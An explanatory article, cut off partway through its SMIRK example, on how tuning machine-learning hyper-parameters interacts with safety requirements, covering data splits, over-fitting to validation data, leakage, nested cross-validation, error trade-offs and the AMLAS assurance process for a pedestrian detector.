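# Tuning hyper-parameters when a machine-learning model must meet safety requirements

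## What do training, validation and test data each do?

Hyper-parameter tuning means choosing the settings of a machine-learning model that training does not set. Developers train many versions of the model with different settings, score each version on examples that were not used in training, and keep the best one. If the model will help to drive a car, fly an aircraft or read medical scans, the developers also have to show that it is safe, and they usually want to use similar scores as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on which data the scores came from and what the developers had already done with those data.

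The models discussed here are trained by supervised learning, which means they learn from examples labelled with the right answer. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal description. A training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is its label. Some unknown function f links inputs to labels, and learning means finding a function h that comes close to f. For a camera model, x is an image and y is what a person says the image shows. One high-definition frame holds over six million numbers, which is partly why nobody writes h by hand. The function h must also work on images outside the training set, which is called generalisation.

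In the example used from here on, a carmaker's team builds a model that takes a single frame from a forward-facing camera and predicts whether a pedestrian is in or near the lane ahead. The team has 100,000 labelled frames from 500 drives, and half of the frames show a pedestrian. Real detectors also draw a box around each person, but a yes-or-no answer makes mistakes easy to count. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a publicly available system of this kind, a machine-learning emergency brake for pedestrians on country roads, and includes its full safety argument. The system runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a vehicle.

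### Parameters and hyper-parameters

A parameter is a number inside the model that training sets automatically. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, and most of its parameters are weights. Each weight determines how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. A large network has millions of weights.

A hyper-parameter is a setting that training does not fit. Examples include the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. The decision threshold is another. The pedestrian model produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the minimum score at which the car should treat the frame as containing a person. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer people but raises more false alarms.

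There is no agreed method for choosing hyper-parameters. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*, a guidance page from the University of York, list the usual options: keeping the software's defaults, following the literature or experience, using trial and error, or using another learning algorithm to search for good values. The last two are iterative.

### One turn of the loop

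The team first assigns 300 drives (60,000 frames) to training and 100 drives (20,000 frames) to validation, and locks away the last 100 as a test set.

Then it picks a first set of hyper-parameters, say 20 layers, a learning rate of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.5, and starts training. The weights begin as random numbers. The program runs a small batch of training frames through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the labels. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with further batches until it has gone through the training data the set number of times. The weights then stay fixed, and the trained network is one candidate model.

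Next the team runs the candidate on the validation frames and counts its mistakes, without changing any weights. Suppose the candidate gets 1,400 of the 20,000 frames wrong, or 7%. The team changes some hyper-parameters, perhaps adding ten layers and lowering the learning rate, then trains again from the start and gets 6.1%. After forty rounds of this, the best candidate has an error rate of 5.0%.

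Ashmore and colleagues note that developers may move cases between the training and validation sets from one round to the next. Cross-validation does this systematically. The team cuts the data into, say, five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out.

When the team has settled on a candidate, it freezes everything, including the threshold, and runs the model on the test set. Suppose the model gets 1,060 of 20,000 frames wrong, or 5.3%. The team should report this figure rather than the 5.0% validation error, because it picked the model for having a low validation error. The University of Cambridge's course handout *Dataset splitting* advises developers to strictly limit how often they evaluate on the test data, ideally to once.

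### Error rates and over-fitting

The measured error rate is the share of wrong outputs on a given data set:

measured error rate = (number of cases where h(x) ≠ y) / (number of cases)

The true error rate is the expected share of wrong outputs over all the cases the model will handle in use. Nobody can measure it directly, but the error rate on the test frames is a fair estimate if those frames resemble what the cars will encounter and nothing about the model depended on them.

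The rate measured on the training data is a much poorer guide, because training adjusted the weights to reduce errors on those frames. A program that stored every training frame with its label and labelled every other frame "no pedestrian" would have zero training error but would miss every pedestrian in a new frame.

A single error rate can also hide dangerous mistakes. If only one frame in twenty showed a pedestrian, a model that always output "no" would have a 5% error rate, the same as the best validation result of the carmaker's team. Safety engineers therefore set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

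Over-fitting means that a model does better on the data used to build or choose it than on new data from the same source, usually because it has learned chance features of the sample along with the real pattern. Under-fitting means that the model has not learned the pattern even in the training data. The figures below are invented, but the patterns are typical. In practice, the team would fill in the last column only for the candidate it chose.

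| Candidate | Training error | Validation error | Test error | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny network, few passes | 18.0% | 18.3% | 18.5% | Under-fitting |
| Huge network, very many passes | 0.2% | 11.0% | 11.4% | Over-fitting to the training data |
| Medium network | 4.1% | 5.0% | 5.3% | Good fit |
| Medium network, best of several hundred tries on a small validation set | 4.0% | 4.4% | 7.1% | Over-fitting to the validation data |

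The under-fitted model has similarly high errors on all three datasets. Ordinary over-fitting produces a gap between training and validation error, so the developers can see it while they work. A small gap is normal, as in the third row. The last row is awkward for anyone who has to argue that a model is safe, because its training and validation errors look as good as those in the third row, and only data from outside the loop reveal the problem.

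### Independence depends on what the data influenced

The fourth row can arise even when no weights are fitted to the validation data. A thought experiment given to University of Cambridge students shows how. A developer has 100 test items and wants to beat a rival method that scores 68%. His own method scores 64%. He changes a setting and gets 62%, then keeps trying until the eighth experiment gives 77%. He stops there and reports that result. If both methods always get 40% of cases right and do no better than a coin toss on the other 60%, both have a true accuracy of 70%, and each change of settings only tosses the coins again.

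If exactly 40 of the 100 items are the reliable ones, a single run scores 77% or better about one time in twenty, and the best of eight independent runs does so nearly one time in three. The developer has not improved anything, even though every score he collected is an accurate count.

So a data set is independent only of the decisions that it did not influence. This depends on how a particular model was developed, and can't be determined from the files alone. If the carmaker's team moved its validation frames to a folder named "test" after forty rounds and ran the winning candidate on them, it would get 5.0% again, and that figure would still be a validation result. The same frames could still serve as a clean test for another company's model, provided that its developers had never used them or learnt anything from results on them.

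Test data can also influence a model through the decisions of the people developing it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, gives an example. A team tests a model on its internal test data, finds that the model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, and collects more images of that sort. This is sensible, but the internal test data have now influenced the next model, even though no model was trained on them. The next model's score on the same test images is therefore weaker evidence than the first model's was.

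### Leakage

Data leakage happens when information from the data meant for evaluating a model influences how that model is built. Developers can cause it by splitting the data badly, even if they never look at a test result.

In the carmaker's video, recorded at 25 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves a little over half a metre between frames, so neighbouring frames are almost identical, with the same woman at the kerb and the same parked van behind her. If the team had split all 100,000 frames at random, with 60% going to training, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of a typical validation frame's two immediate neighbours was in the training data. The model could then score well by recognising the van. The test frames would have the same problem, so the validation and test errors would be similar and both would be too low.

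*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes this fault in VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone footage over cities, when researchers split it at random. The first remedy is to keep each video in a single set, which is why the carmaker's team divided its data by drive. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) supports that rule and also tests a split for leakage by deliberately adding some test images to the training data and measuring how the score changes. In its experiments, a leakage of 10–20% raised performance sharply if the split had been clean, but never by more than 5% if the split already had leakage.

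Splitting the data by whole drives may not be enough, because two drives in different weeks can pass the same crossing. The survey *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the training, validation and test parts of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving data sets, often revisit the same places. When researchers separated the parts by geography, map-building models performed significantly worse. Duplicate images are also common. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap with the training images in every collection it analysed. In ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, what it classes as hard leakage affected 1.54% of the test images. Even this small share may be of the same order as the error rate a safety requirement allows.

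### The words clash

The same word can have two meanings across these fields. The table lists what each field calls the data for each job.

| Job | Machine-learning textbooks | AMLAS | FDA glossary | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the parameters | Training data | Training data, part of the "development data" | Training data | Training data |
| Comparing and tuning hyper-parameters | Validation, development or tuning data | Validation data, also part of the "development data" | Tuning data | Validation data |
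| The developers' own check of candidates | No separate name | Internal test data | No separate name | No separate name |
| Final judgement | Test data | Verification data | Test data | Testing data |

"Development data" has more than one meaning. In the Cambridge handout, the development set is used only for tuning, while Hawkins and colleagues use "development data" for the training and validation data together. "Validation" is more confusing, because regulators differ on whether to use it for tuning. The US Food and Drug Administration generally avoids this use in its glossary, an educational resource with no legal force, because "validation" has a specific definition in its regulations. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does use the word for tuning. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, refers to tuning "non-learnable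 parameters", meaning hyper-parameters. Under this definition, the validation set can be a fixed or changing part of the training set, so cross-validation fits.

The two kinds of data in the last row also differ in what they contain. A textbook test set is a random sample from the same source as the training data. Verification data in AMLAS, as Paterson and colleagues explain, tend to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as fog combined with low light. An error rate on such data therefore does not directly estimate the true error rate.

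From here on, "training data" and "validation data" have their textbook meanings. "Internal test data" are cases that the developers keep out of training and tuning and use to check candidate models themselves, like the 20,000 locked frames in the example. "Verification data" are cases hidden from the developers, which someone else uses to judge the model they offer for release. "Test set" is the general term for data used to judge a model after fitting.

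In safety engineering, a safety requirement is a stated limit that the model must meet, which engineers derive from the hazards of the whole system. For example, Paterson and colleagues require a stop-sign detector to detect signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which a sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, and to have a probability of false detection below 1% in each frame. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

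## How do hyper-parameter choices affect over-fitting and the error rate?

The carmaker's team cut its validation error from 7% to 5.0% by changing settings and retraining. To decide what to change, developers mostly read learning curves, which plot the error or loss against the number of training steps, with one curve for the training data and another for the validation data. When both curves level off at a high error, the model is under-fitting. When the training curve keeps falling but the validation curve turns upward, the model is over-fitting.

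### What each setting does

A larger network can represent more complicated patterns, so its training error falls. It can also memorise more chance features of the training data, though with modern networks this often does less harm than expected. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained a small and a large version of EfficientNet, an image network, on five kinds of medical image, fifty times each. The larger version raised average test accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% on breast ultrasound and from 86.7% to 91.1% on OCT scans, but accuracy hardly changed on the other three. Even the small version had 5.3 million parameters, far more than the number of training images in any of the tasks. The number of parameters therefore predicts over-fitting poorly, and the gap between the two curves is a better guide.

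If the learning rate is too low, training is slow and may end before the model has learned much. If it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss fluctuates. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested increasingly high learning rates and found that accuracy began to fall at the same rate at which repeated runs with identical settings began to differ in real quality.

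More training steps lower the training error but may eventually raise the error on new data. With early stopping, the program saves a copy of the weights at intervals, scores each copy on the validation data and keeps the best. This limits over-fitting to the training data, but every saved copy is another candidate, so forty runs with fifty copies each would give the team 2,000 candidates to compare on the same 20,000 frames. Choosing the copy on test data instead can inflate the test score. In one experiment on brightening dark photographs in *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026), it did so by 0.08 to 0.16 decibels.

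Early stopping is one form of regularisation, the general name for measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another is weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

loss with weight decay = loss on the labels + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The hyper-parameter λ sets the size of the penalty on large weights. Smaller weights generally make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input, which makes it harder for the network to fit one odd frame. If λ is too large, the network can't fit the real pattern either.

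Data augmentation adds altered copies of training frames, such as mirrored or darkened ones, and keeps their labels. This usually raises the training error a little and lowers the validation error. The labels must stay correct, so a random crop that cuts out a labelled pedestrian does harm. Jordan found that augmentation also makes repeated training runs more alike, though the mechanism remained unclear.

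Class weights multiply the loss on frames of a given class. If 2% of frames show a pedestrian, a weight of 49 on those frames gives the two classes equal influence on training. The model then usually misses fewer pedestrians and raises more false alarms. Lowering the decision threshold after training has a similar effect without retraining the model.

The random seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator, and so determines the initial weights and the order of the training batches. Tuning it is mostly a waste of time. Jordan trained one network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and changed only the seed. Average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs passed 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. In very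 short runs, networks that did better on one half also tended to do better on the other, probably because some had learned more of the task.

| Change | Over-fitting | Error on new data | Signal for making the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Can rise, mainly with few examples | Often falls | Both errors level off high |
| Higher learning rate | Little direct effect | Falls, then rises sharply | Training loss falls very slowly; if it jumps about, lower the rate |
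| More training steps | Rises | Falls, then may rise | Both curves are still falling at the end; if the validation error has turned up, stop earlier |
| Stronger weight decay | Falls | Falls, then rises | Wide gap between the curves |
| More augmentation | Falls | Usually falls | Wide gap, and no more real data to collect |
| Higher weight on pedestrian frames | Can rise on those frames | Fewer misses, more false alarms | Overall error falls while the miss rate stays high |
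| Different seed | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | Repeated runs differ as much as the settings do; average several runs |
| Lower decision threshold | No effect on the weights | Fewer misses, more false alarms | None in the loss curves; plot both errors at every threshold |

The table covers each setting separately, but the settings interact. A longer training run may need stronger weight decay, and a change in class weights usually calls for a new threshold. Developers therefore search over combinations of settings.

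### Searching for good settings

Many developers tune hyper-parameters by hand. They look at the learning curves, guess what is wrong and try again, so each new setting depends on the earlier scores.

In a grid search, the developer lists a few values for each hyper-parameter and trains a model for every combination. Five values for each of six hyper-parameters make 15,625 combinations. In a random search, the developer sets a range for each hyper-parameter and draws combinations at random. This often covers the important settings better with the same number of training runs. If only the learning rate matters, the developer tests three learning rates in nine runs with a three-by-three grid, but nine with a random search.

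Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores of the hyper-parameter combinations tried so far. The model predicts the score of each untried combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries a combination whose predicted score is good or highly uncertain, adds the result to the data and repeats. This usually takes fewer training runs than a grid search.

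Grid and random searches can fix the full list of settings before any are scored, whereas hand tuning and Bayesian optimisation use earlier scores to decide what to try next. All four methods choose the final settings by their validation scores, so all four can over-fit to the validation data. But a search guided by earlier scores can fit the chance features of those data more closely.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that tuning hyper-parameters can over-fit the data used for cross-validation. They used artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They drew a thousand samples of 64 points each and fitted a simple classifier to each sample. An automatic search then adjusted the hyper-parameters in small steps to lower the cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation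 error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. The classifier had only three hyper-parameters, and having more of them or less data would leave more room for this kind of over-fitting.

### Plain and nested cross-validation

Cross-validation uses scarce data more fully than a single split into training and validation data. With k equal parts, its usual name is k-fold cross-validation. The carmaker's team could apply it to the 400 drives outside its test set, with k = 5:

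1. Divide the drives into five groups of 80.
2. Pick one combination of hyper-parameters. Train on four groups and measure the error rate on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each group has been left out once, and average the five error rates.
4. Do the same for every other combination, and choose the one with the lowest average.
5. Train a final model on all 400 drives with the chosen combination.

The average in step 3 is a reasonable estimate for one combination that the team fixed in advance. The lowest average in step 4 is too optimistic, because the team chose it for being low. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple argument. Suppose k combinations all have the same true error E, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below E. If the estimates are independent,

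P(lowest estimate < E) = 1 − (1/2)^k

where k now counts combinations, not groups. With five combinations this is already 97%. Real estimates come from the same data and tend to rise and fall together, so the probability is usually lower.

Varma and Simon measured the bias on data that contained nothing to learn. Each data set had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample standing in for gene readings. The true error of any classifier was therefore 50%. After they tuned one hyper-parameter of a standard classifier, its cross-validation error averaged 37.8%. For another classifier with two tuned hyper-parameters, the average was 41.7%. For both classifiers, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the data sets.

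Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias by treating the tuning as part of the training:

1. Set aside one of the five groups of drives.
2. Run the whole tuning procedure on the other 320 drives. Divide them into five new groups, compare all the combinations, choose one and train a model with it on all 320 drives.
3. Measure that model's error on the 80 drives set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat for the other four groups. The winning combination may differ from one group to the next.
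5. Average the five error rates from step 3. This average is the estimate.
6. Run the tuning procedure once more on all 400 drives to produce the final model.

In the experiment on random data, nested cross-validation brought the error estimate for the first classifier to 54.2%, a little above the true 50%. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't be the whole reason, since a classifier trained on fewer samples of pure noise still has a true error of 50%. Leaving out one sample also leaves its class outnumbered 19 to 20 in the training data, which probably biased the classifier towards the wrong class.

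With 40 combinations, the plain procedure takes 201 training runs and the nested one takes 1,206, which is more than most teams can run for a large network. The bias that nesting is meant to avoid may also be negligible when developers compare only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which deals with models that predict a chemical's activity from its structure.

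A safety case also needs an error estimate for the model that goes into the car. The nested estimate averages over five models that nobody will release, so it describes the training and tuning procedure. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one particular trained classifier. The carmaker would still need its 100 locked drives to make a claim about the released model.

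### Misses and false alarms

Every one of these procedures needs a number to minimise, and the overall error rate is a bad choice for a pedestrian detector. Suppose the team collects 10,000 validation frames from ordinary driving, where pedestrians are much rarer than in its original data. Only 200 of the frames show one. The team compares two settings:

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Overall error | Share of pedestrian frames missed | Share of empty frames with a false alarm |
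|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 180 | 2.0% | 10% | 1.8% |
| B | 6 | 294 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.0% |

A search for the lowest overall error would choose A, which misses more than three times as many pedestrians as B. Moving from A to B avoids 14 misses and adds 114 false alarms, so B is better if a miss does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. For an emergency brake, a miss surely does, although braking hard unnecessarily can cause a rear-end crash.

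A and B could even be the same network with two different thresholds. In that case, B's threshold lies between the sixth and seventh lowest scores among the 200 pedestrian frames, so its value depends on a few unusual frames. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a paper on models that may decline to answer, suggests resampling the data many times and recomputing the threshold each time to see how much it varies.

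The miss rate is an average over cases that differ in difficulty and in importance for safety. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) evaluated eight pedestrian detectors and found that they consistently missed more people when something partly hid them. Very small figures in the image are also hard to detect, but *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) leaves them out of its analysis, partly because they are probably far away and may matter less for braking. Tuning could therefore lower the overall miss rate by detecting more distant people, while the detector still misses a nearby child partly hidden by a parked car.

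One way to respect both kinds of error is constrained tuning. The team sets a limit on one error and minimises the other:

minimise the false-alarm rate, subject to a miss rate of at most 5%

If the team doesn't yet know what limit it wants, it can use multi-objective tuning, which searches for good compromises between the two errors. Suppose it tries three more settings:

| Setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | On the Pareto front? |
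|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.8% | Yes |
| B | 3% | 3.0% | Yes |
| C | 6% | 4.0% | No, B is better on both |
| D | 1% | 10.0% | Yes |
| E | 4% | 2.5% | Yes |

The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other setting beats on one error without doing worse on the other. C is not on the front, so there is no reason to choose it. Choosing among the other four requires a judgement about harm, which the safety engineers should make rather than the search program. Under the 5% limit, the right choice is E.

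E's miss rate of 4% comes from only eight misses on validation data, and the search chose E partly because that rate was low, so E's true miss rate could well be above 5%. Statistical methods can address this problem by choosing a setting with a guarantee on its error rate.

### Choosing among tied candidates

Several candidates often have almost the same score. Whether to treat them as tied depends on how much the scores vary with the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons of medical-imaging models. When the seed alone moved each score by about one percentage point, a developer needed a difference of more than three points to be confident that one model was better, and a larger test set could not change that. They estimated the seed effect from small data sets and expect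 it to be smaller on larger ones. *Order Matters* (2026), for instance, reports standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 points over three seeds for object detectors scored out of 100 on a large photo collection. A team should measure the spread for its own model.

Candidates that tie on the validation data can still behave very differently on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. An arbitrary choice such as the seed then determines which of these models the developer gets.

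To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then ran all 50 on stress tests, which each probe a particular behaviour. Some of these tests used the ordinary test images with artificial faults added at the highest strength. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and surroundings.

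| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over the 50 models, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

As expected, every kind of fault lowered the average accuracy. The faults also widened the differences in accuracy between models, which were more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which models would be most accurate on images with artificial faults.

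D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' scores varied significantly more on these images than on the standard test set. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type. The evidence from ten skin-condition models is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within two skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain one of those results, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

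The last medical case was a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the 15 versions of the model differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each reversed many of their decisions after the changes, but mostly at different times or for different patients.

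Jordan's finding that a lucky seed's advantage is mostly noise is consistent with these results, because it applies to new data from the same source as the old. When the test data came from a different source, Jordan found real differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern, with a spread that looked like random error on ordinary ImageNet but was too large for that on ObjectNet. So repeating the training and keeping the model with the best validation score is nearly useless, but repeating it and comparing the models under fog or glare may reveal real differences.

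Models with similar overall scores can also disagree on individual cases, even on ordinary data. In their main experiment, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,000 medical-imaging models, 50 for each combination of task and network type. Only two were statistically distinguishable from the best model in their group. Yet the diagnosis depended on the random seed for between 1.2% of images, for one network on blood cells, and 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. The models with the best validation scores often did worse on the test set. The run used to tune the hyper-parameters was no better than the others in its group.

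D'Amour and colleagues recommend choosing among tied models by extra criteria from the application. For the carmaker, these could include the miss rate at night, the miss rate in another city, and whether the output changes when someone edits the colour of a pedestrian's coat. Meeting the extra criteria need not reduce accuracy. For example, the kidney model did just as well on ordinary data when the researchers removed the time stamps from its input.

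The team should write down the criteria before it sees the results. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) warns that a large set of equally good models lets people pick the one that supports the story they want to tell. Stress tests used to help choose a model become validation data, so the team needs new stress cases to show that the chosen model is safe.

The alternative is to keep several tied models and combine their outputs. D'Amour and colleagues point out that averaging can do worse than carefully choosing one model, since some of the models may fail badly in new conditions. Lockfisch and colleagues got better accuracy and stability by having the group give no answer when its members' predictions differed. In a hospital, a doctor can look at those cases. No one can review them in the half second before an emergency brake must act, so the team would have to decide in advance what the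 car does when the predictions differ. On some images all 50 models gave the same wrong answer, so matching predictions are not always correct.

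## How is the loop changed when a model must meet safety requirements?

So far, the carmaker's team has tuned its pedestrian model until the scores stopped improving. When the model must meet a safety requirement, engineers first set limits based on what could go wrong with the whole car. The team keeps a written record of its choices, and people who did not build the model then test it on data the team has never seen. The fullest public account of this process is AMLAS, the University of York method that Hawkins and colleagues published as guidance in 2021. The same six researchers published a revised version in a journal in 2025, cited here as Paterson and colleagues.

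AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Together they produce 34 documents, data sets and other items for the safety case. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) describes software that carries these items from one stage to the next.

### From a hazard to a number

Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as an example. The engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They also estimate how many stop signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives them the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so they work out how many of those frames the detector must get right for the car to respond safely. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away detection has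 to start.

This analysis leads to the limit quoted earlier, correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A similar analysis gives the 1% limit on false detections. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, since a car on a motorway should not stop for a sign that applies only to the exit.

When a requirement about signs is turned into a limit on frames, it protects people only if the engineers have also considered whether misses come in clusters. At 50 km/h and 25 frames per second, a car covers the last 80 metres in about six seconds and records about 144 frames. A detector that missed seven scattered frames of every sign would meet the 95% limit, probably without harm. But the limit would also allow a detector that detected nineteen signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth, which was behind a branch, and the car would drive straight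 through that junction.

The team next turns the limits into something it can measure during development. The detector draws a box around each sign, and engineers compare this box with the correct one by their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

A perfect box has an IoU of 1. Average precision summarises, across all decision thresholds, what share of the signs the detector finds and what share of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if its IoU is high enough. Paterson and colleagues require an average precision of at least 0.90.

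A single number such as average precision is convenient for tuning, but a detector that scores well on it can still miss too many signs at the one threshold the car will use. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that relying too much on one measure is likely to produce models that pass but still behave in unintended ways. The team should therefore also check misses, false alarms and positions separately, at the threshold it plans to use.

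AMLAS calls for at least two kinds of requirement, performance and robustness. The 0.90 limit is a performance requirement. A robustness requirement sets the range of conditions in which the model must still perform well. The stop-sign detector must meet the 0.90 limit across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data must include every one of these 1,728 combinations that can occur.

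In medicine, the limit may be based on how well human experts do the same task. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for referring patients with retinal disease. Its developers compared it with eight specialists. The model labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times.

### One candidate's path through the loop

AMLAS uses development data (the training and validation data together), internal test data and verification data. The carmaker's 100 locked drives are internal test data, so the company would still need a verification set that its developers never see.

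In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes those with signs that do not exist on British roads. It has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. It then trains a network that already works in a self-driving truck further on the new data, trying different training techniques and settings. This produces many candidate networks.

A candidate that does well on the development data goes on to the internal test. The two versions of AMLAS differ slightly on which candidates to test. In the 2021 version, Hawkins and colleagues have the team test every candidate on the internal test data. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues reserve this test for candidates that the team believes are suitable for deployment, so the same data should be used less often. In their own example, however, the team uses the internal test data as validation data, running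 many candidates on them, keeping those that meet the limits, and picking the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms.

If the candidate fails, the team changes the settings and trains again, or collects more data of the kind that caused the failures. If no candidate can pass, the team has to return to the data stage, the requirements stage or both.

Changing a requirement after a failure can be legitimate if the analysis of the car has changed, but lowering the limit just to match the team's best score would be indefensible. Hawkins and colleagues accept a lighter requirement where a component without machine learning provides a backup. A reliable map of stop signs could be such a backup. New evidence can also add requirements. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate-cancer diagnosis system whose use in hospitals revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed.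 The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A model could have met all the original requirements and still been dangerous in this way.

Once the candidate passes and the developers consider it fit for release, testers evaluate it on the verification data for the first time. For the stop-sign detector, these data include extra images at the extremes of the expected conditions, and combinations known to trouble human drivers or earlier self-driving systems. The testers also increase simulated fog until the average precision drops below 0.90, which happens at a fog strength of 0.5 in the illustrative plot. This number is useful only if someone can show what 0.5 looks like on a real road and that the car will not encounter thicker fog.

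The model may change slightly even after it passes verification, because the car's computer may need a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware.

### The two logs

During tuning, the developers keep a model development log in which they record and justify every key decision, including the type of model, the software tools, the hyper-parameters and the threshold, and explain how each choice affected performance or robustness. In one sample entry from Hawkins and colleagues, the developers set the threshold to keep the number of false positives in the development data below a stated figure. In another, they stopped training once the loss had barely changed for ten iterations. If a candidate later fails the internal test, the log may help the developers work out what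 to change.

The people who verify the model keep a separate verification log of the tests they ran, their reasons for each one and the range of conditions covered. They also have to document how they kept the verification data away from the developers.

A safety case in AMLAS is a tree of claims, with evidence at the ends of the branches. The development log supports the claims that the type of model, its settings and the development process were appropriate. The internal test results support the claim that the selected model met the requirements on the internal test data. The verification log supports the claim that verification was independent of development, and the verification results support the claim that the model meets each requirement. An assessor who doubts a claim can follow its branch to a specific document and check the evidence.

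Paterson and colleagues renamed the verification log "verification data justification" in their diagrams, although their text still mentions a log. The renamed log must also support the claim that the verification data are good enough to test what each requirement was meant to achieve. They say these data need not be balanced or complete. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues had asked for balance and completeness checks on all three data sets, but they also advised testers to concentrate on challenging conditions.

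### Why the verification data stay hidden

Hawkins and colleagues want testers to try to break the model in realistic ways. A good verification set may well include situations that are unlikely to appear in a development set that reflects normal driving, such as a car coming the wrong way on an icy road in fog and rain.

If the developers could see this image, they could add it to the training data, or keep adjusting the settings until some candidate got it right. The model would then handle this image correctly but might still fail on other wrong-way cars in bad weather. Hiding the data forces the developers to work on the whole class of failure, because they do not know which examples the testers have chosen.

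This can go wrong even when the developers are honest. An engineer who hears that the model failed on "the foggy one with the van" will naturally look for more pictures of vans in fog.

How independent the verification must be depends on how critical the model is. At the least, the verification data should be separate from the development data, for instance by coming from a different hospital. For a more critical model, different engineers or even a different organisation may need to do the verification. Hawkins and colleagues leave each project to decide how much separation its level of risk requires. The carmaker might accept a separate team in the same company for a model that only sounds a warning, but use an outside company for one that can brake the car.

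### SMIRK, a complete public example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian emergency brake introduced earlier. The conditions are limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector can then prevent braking if the image differs too much from the training data.

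The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. A miss is more likely to kill, but the driver can still brake. If the car brakes hard for no reason, the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. This helps explain why SMIRK has a much stricter limit on false positives than on misses.

The requirement to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres reuses a figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance instead of one from such an analysis. The SMIRK team then checked the figure in simulation.

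The simulator had eight human figures and five plain shapes. Each figure walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios, and the team used each figure in only one data set.

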